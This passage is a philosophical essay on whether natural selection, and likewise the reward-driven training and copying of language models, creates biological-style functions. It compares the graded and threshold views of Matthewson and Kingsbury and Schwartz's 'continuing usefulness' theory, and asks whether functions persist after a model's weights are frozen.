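John Matthewson argued in 2020 that natural selection comes in degrees, which raises the question of whether functions do too. In one of his examples, which Kingsbury discusses, selection favoured nostril hairs because they keep out particles. It favoured working chloride channels in our cells far more strongly, since people without them have cystic fibrosis. Selection is also weaker where food is fairly plentiful, because animals compete less for it. Yet we usually say a trait either has a function or doesn't. Matthewson thinks we must either find a principled threshold above which selection creates a function, or accept that functions come in degrees. He finds the second option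 better motivated, although it would complicate any theory that relies on functions to define disease or to explain what thoughts are about.

Garson draws a similar conclusion from his own theory. If functions depend on populations, and a collection can be more or less of a population, then functions come in degrees.

Kingsbury replies that there is a principled threshold, which is any selection at all. On this view, keeping out particles is a function of nostril hairs just as fully as chloride channels have their function. The worry is that this would create far too many functions. If the sound of the heart once slightly helped someone's ancestor, for example, making that sound would be one of the heart's functions. Kingsbury accepts that traits may have more functions than we usually notice, but denies that every useful effect would be one. Holding up glasses would still not be a function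 of noses, because it never led people with noses to leave more offspring than people without noses.

Suppose the company's model begins half of its answers with a short summary, and the program rewards only those answers. If the summaries spread according to the replicator equation with a step size of 0.05, they appear in about 82% of answers after 30 updates. With a step size of 0.001, the same number of updates produces much less selection, and the summaries appear in just under 51% of answers.

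On Matthewson's graded view, the disposition to begin with a summary gets a considerable function from the first run and a slight one from the second. On Kingsbury's view, it gets a full function from both, as long as the reward caused the increase. That condition matters most in the second run, where the rise of less than one percentage point could be due to chance, because the program learns only from the answers the model happens to write. The engineers could check this by rewarding answers that don't begin with a summary, as an experimenter rewards a different behaviour in a rat to check for drift. If the rise was due to chance, the disposition would get no function from that run on either view.

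Neither view supports the timescale objection. The examples of weaker selection concern how strongly selection favours a trait and how much individuals compete, neither of which depends on how long selection lasts. Someone could add duration as a further dimension, so that a function becomes stronger with every round. But a short run would then still create a weak function, and the objection was supposed to show that training creates no direct functions at all.

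Matthewson's other example, the peppered moth, is relevant to a model that goes through several kinds of training. In the familiar but simplified story, pale moths were hard to see on pale tree trunks until soot darkened the trunks and favoured dark moths. Cleaner air later favoured pale ones again. Matthewson thinks both colours still have functions, but that the dark colour's function is waning. Kingsbury thinks dark moths have the function of camouflage as fully as pale ones, but can't perform it on pale trunks.

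A model's makers might similarly reward long answers in one run and short ones in the next. If a disposition to write at length survived, then on Kingsbury's reasoning it would have the function for which the first run favoured it, even though the second run worked against it. Her view seems better here, because on any selected-effects theory having a function differs from being able to perform it. Changing the reward may stop the disposition from being useful without changing why it became common.

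### The four versions of the objection

Ayala's bacteria, the antibodies and the finches all reproduce and inherit their traits, so even a theory that requires copying can attribute functions to them after hours, days or a single year. These cases refute the objection that training takes too few years to create functions, unless its defenders can explain why networks would need longer than organisms.

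The objection that there are too few rounds fails for the same reason. One round was enough for the finches, and one round can give a binding site in an antibody a new function. More rounds can build more complicated traits and make it less likely that a result was luck, but a trait needs neither to have a function. So even R1-Zero's disposition to answer a particular question correctly could get a function from one update, if that update made the answer more likely because it was right.

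The biological cases are a much weaker reply to the objection that training involves no parents and offspring. Bacteria, finches and B cells all reproduce, so they can't show that reproduction is unnecessary. Synapses don't reproduce, but someone who insists on copying can say that they have only derived functions. That person must then say the same about dispositions that animals acquire by trial and error, unless repeating an act counts as copying it.

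A model can meet the copying requirement without relying on Garson's theory if a company tests it after training, likes its answers and copies the weights onto thousands of computers. Each copy exists partly because of what the original did, which fits the first part of Millikan's definition of a direct proper function. But the copying happens after training, so it doesn't show that training created the function. The copying would also favour whatever made the company choose the model, which may not be what training rewarded.

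The most serious of the four objections is that training involves no competing variants. Every clear biological case in the table has them, so these cases can't show that functions arise without competition, but we can check whether training has it too. Reinforcement learning seems to, since the model's answers compete for places in a group. Pretraining does only where one part of a network displaces another because of what it does, and the evidence for that comes from small networks. On a theory that requires competition, a weight that never had a rival gets no more of a direct function from 240,000 updates than from one.

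The biological cases refute the two versions of the objection that training is too short that are really about time. The objection about offspring remains for anyone who rejects Garson's theory, and the objection about rivals remains for the parts of a network where nobody has found rivals.

### After the weights stop changing

When a company releases a model, people may use it for years without changing its weights. During that time, no reward reinforces one answer over another. If a function requires recent selection, the model's dispositions would eventually lose their functions even though the model had not changed.

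Schwartz raised a similar problem for organisms. Selection needs variation, and an important trait may hardly vary. He cites an experiment in which Stearns and Kawecki inserted pieces of DNA at random into the genomes of fruit flies. The more a trait mattered to the flies' fitness, the less it varied afterwards. One explanation is that selection favours ways of developing that protect important traits from mutations. The modern history theory might then imply that the traits an organism most depends on have no functions, because there have been no recent variants for selection to remove.

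Something like this can happen in a network before training ends. When every answer in a group names Canberra, each has an advantage of zero, so the update no longer favours naming Canberra. It would be odd if the disposition began to lose its function just when the model had fully acquired the disposition.

Schwartz proposes a "continuing usefulness" theory instead. A trait has a function if selection favoured it for some effect at any time in the past and that effect has recently made an important contribution to survival and reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this idea as a supplement to the modern history theory for periods when variation is absent. The theory also excludes vestiges. In an example from Sterelny and Griffiths's *Sex and Death* (1999), the human appendix evolved because it housed bacteria that digested cellulose for our distant ancestors, but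 this no longer increases our fitness.

A model doesn't survive and reproduce as an organism does, so we would have to adapt Schwartz's second condition. The closest equivalent is probably that a company goes on running and copying the model because of what it does. On this version, a disposition to answer questions correctly would keep its function, but a disposition to write code for a program that nobody uses any more would become a vestige. Under Millikan's original theory, the second disposition would keep its function too, despite being useless.

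Even if vestiges lack functions, that doesn't show that a useful trait needs continued selection to keep its function, because vestiges are no longer useful. Adult cats suggest that it doesn't. Closing one eye of an adult cat doesn't make the open eye rapidly take over cortical cells, as it does in a kitten, so the competition that decided which synapses survived is largely over. If those synapses acquired the function of making cortical cells respond to one eye, it would be strange to say that they lose it as the cat gets older.

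The modern history theory was designed for lineages, in which a useless trait tends to decay over many generations. A model in use is more like an adult cat than a species that has stopped evolving. Griffiths's definition of "recent" can't be applied to frozen weights, because if the weights never mutate, no period is long enough for a useless disposition to regress.

Whether a function outlasts training affects whether later damage counts as a malfunction. Suppose training gave a model the disposition to name Canberra, and an error in copying the file later damages the weights so that the model can no longer do so. If the function outlasts training, the damaged copy is malfunctioning. If the function lapsed when selection stopped being recent, the same damage would be a malfunction in the first month after training but not ten years later, even though the weights were identical until the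 damage.
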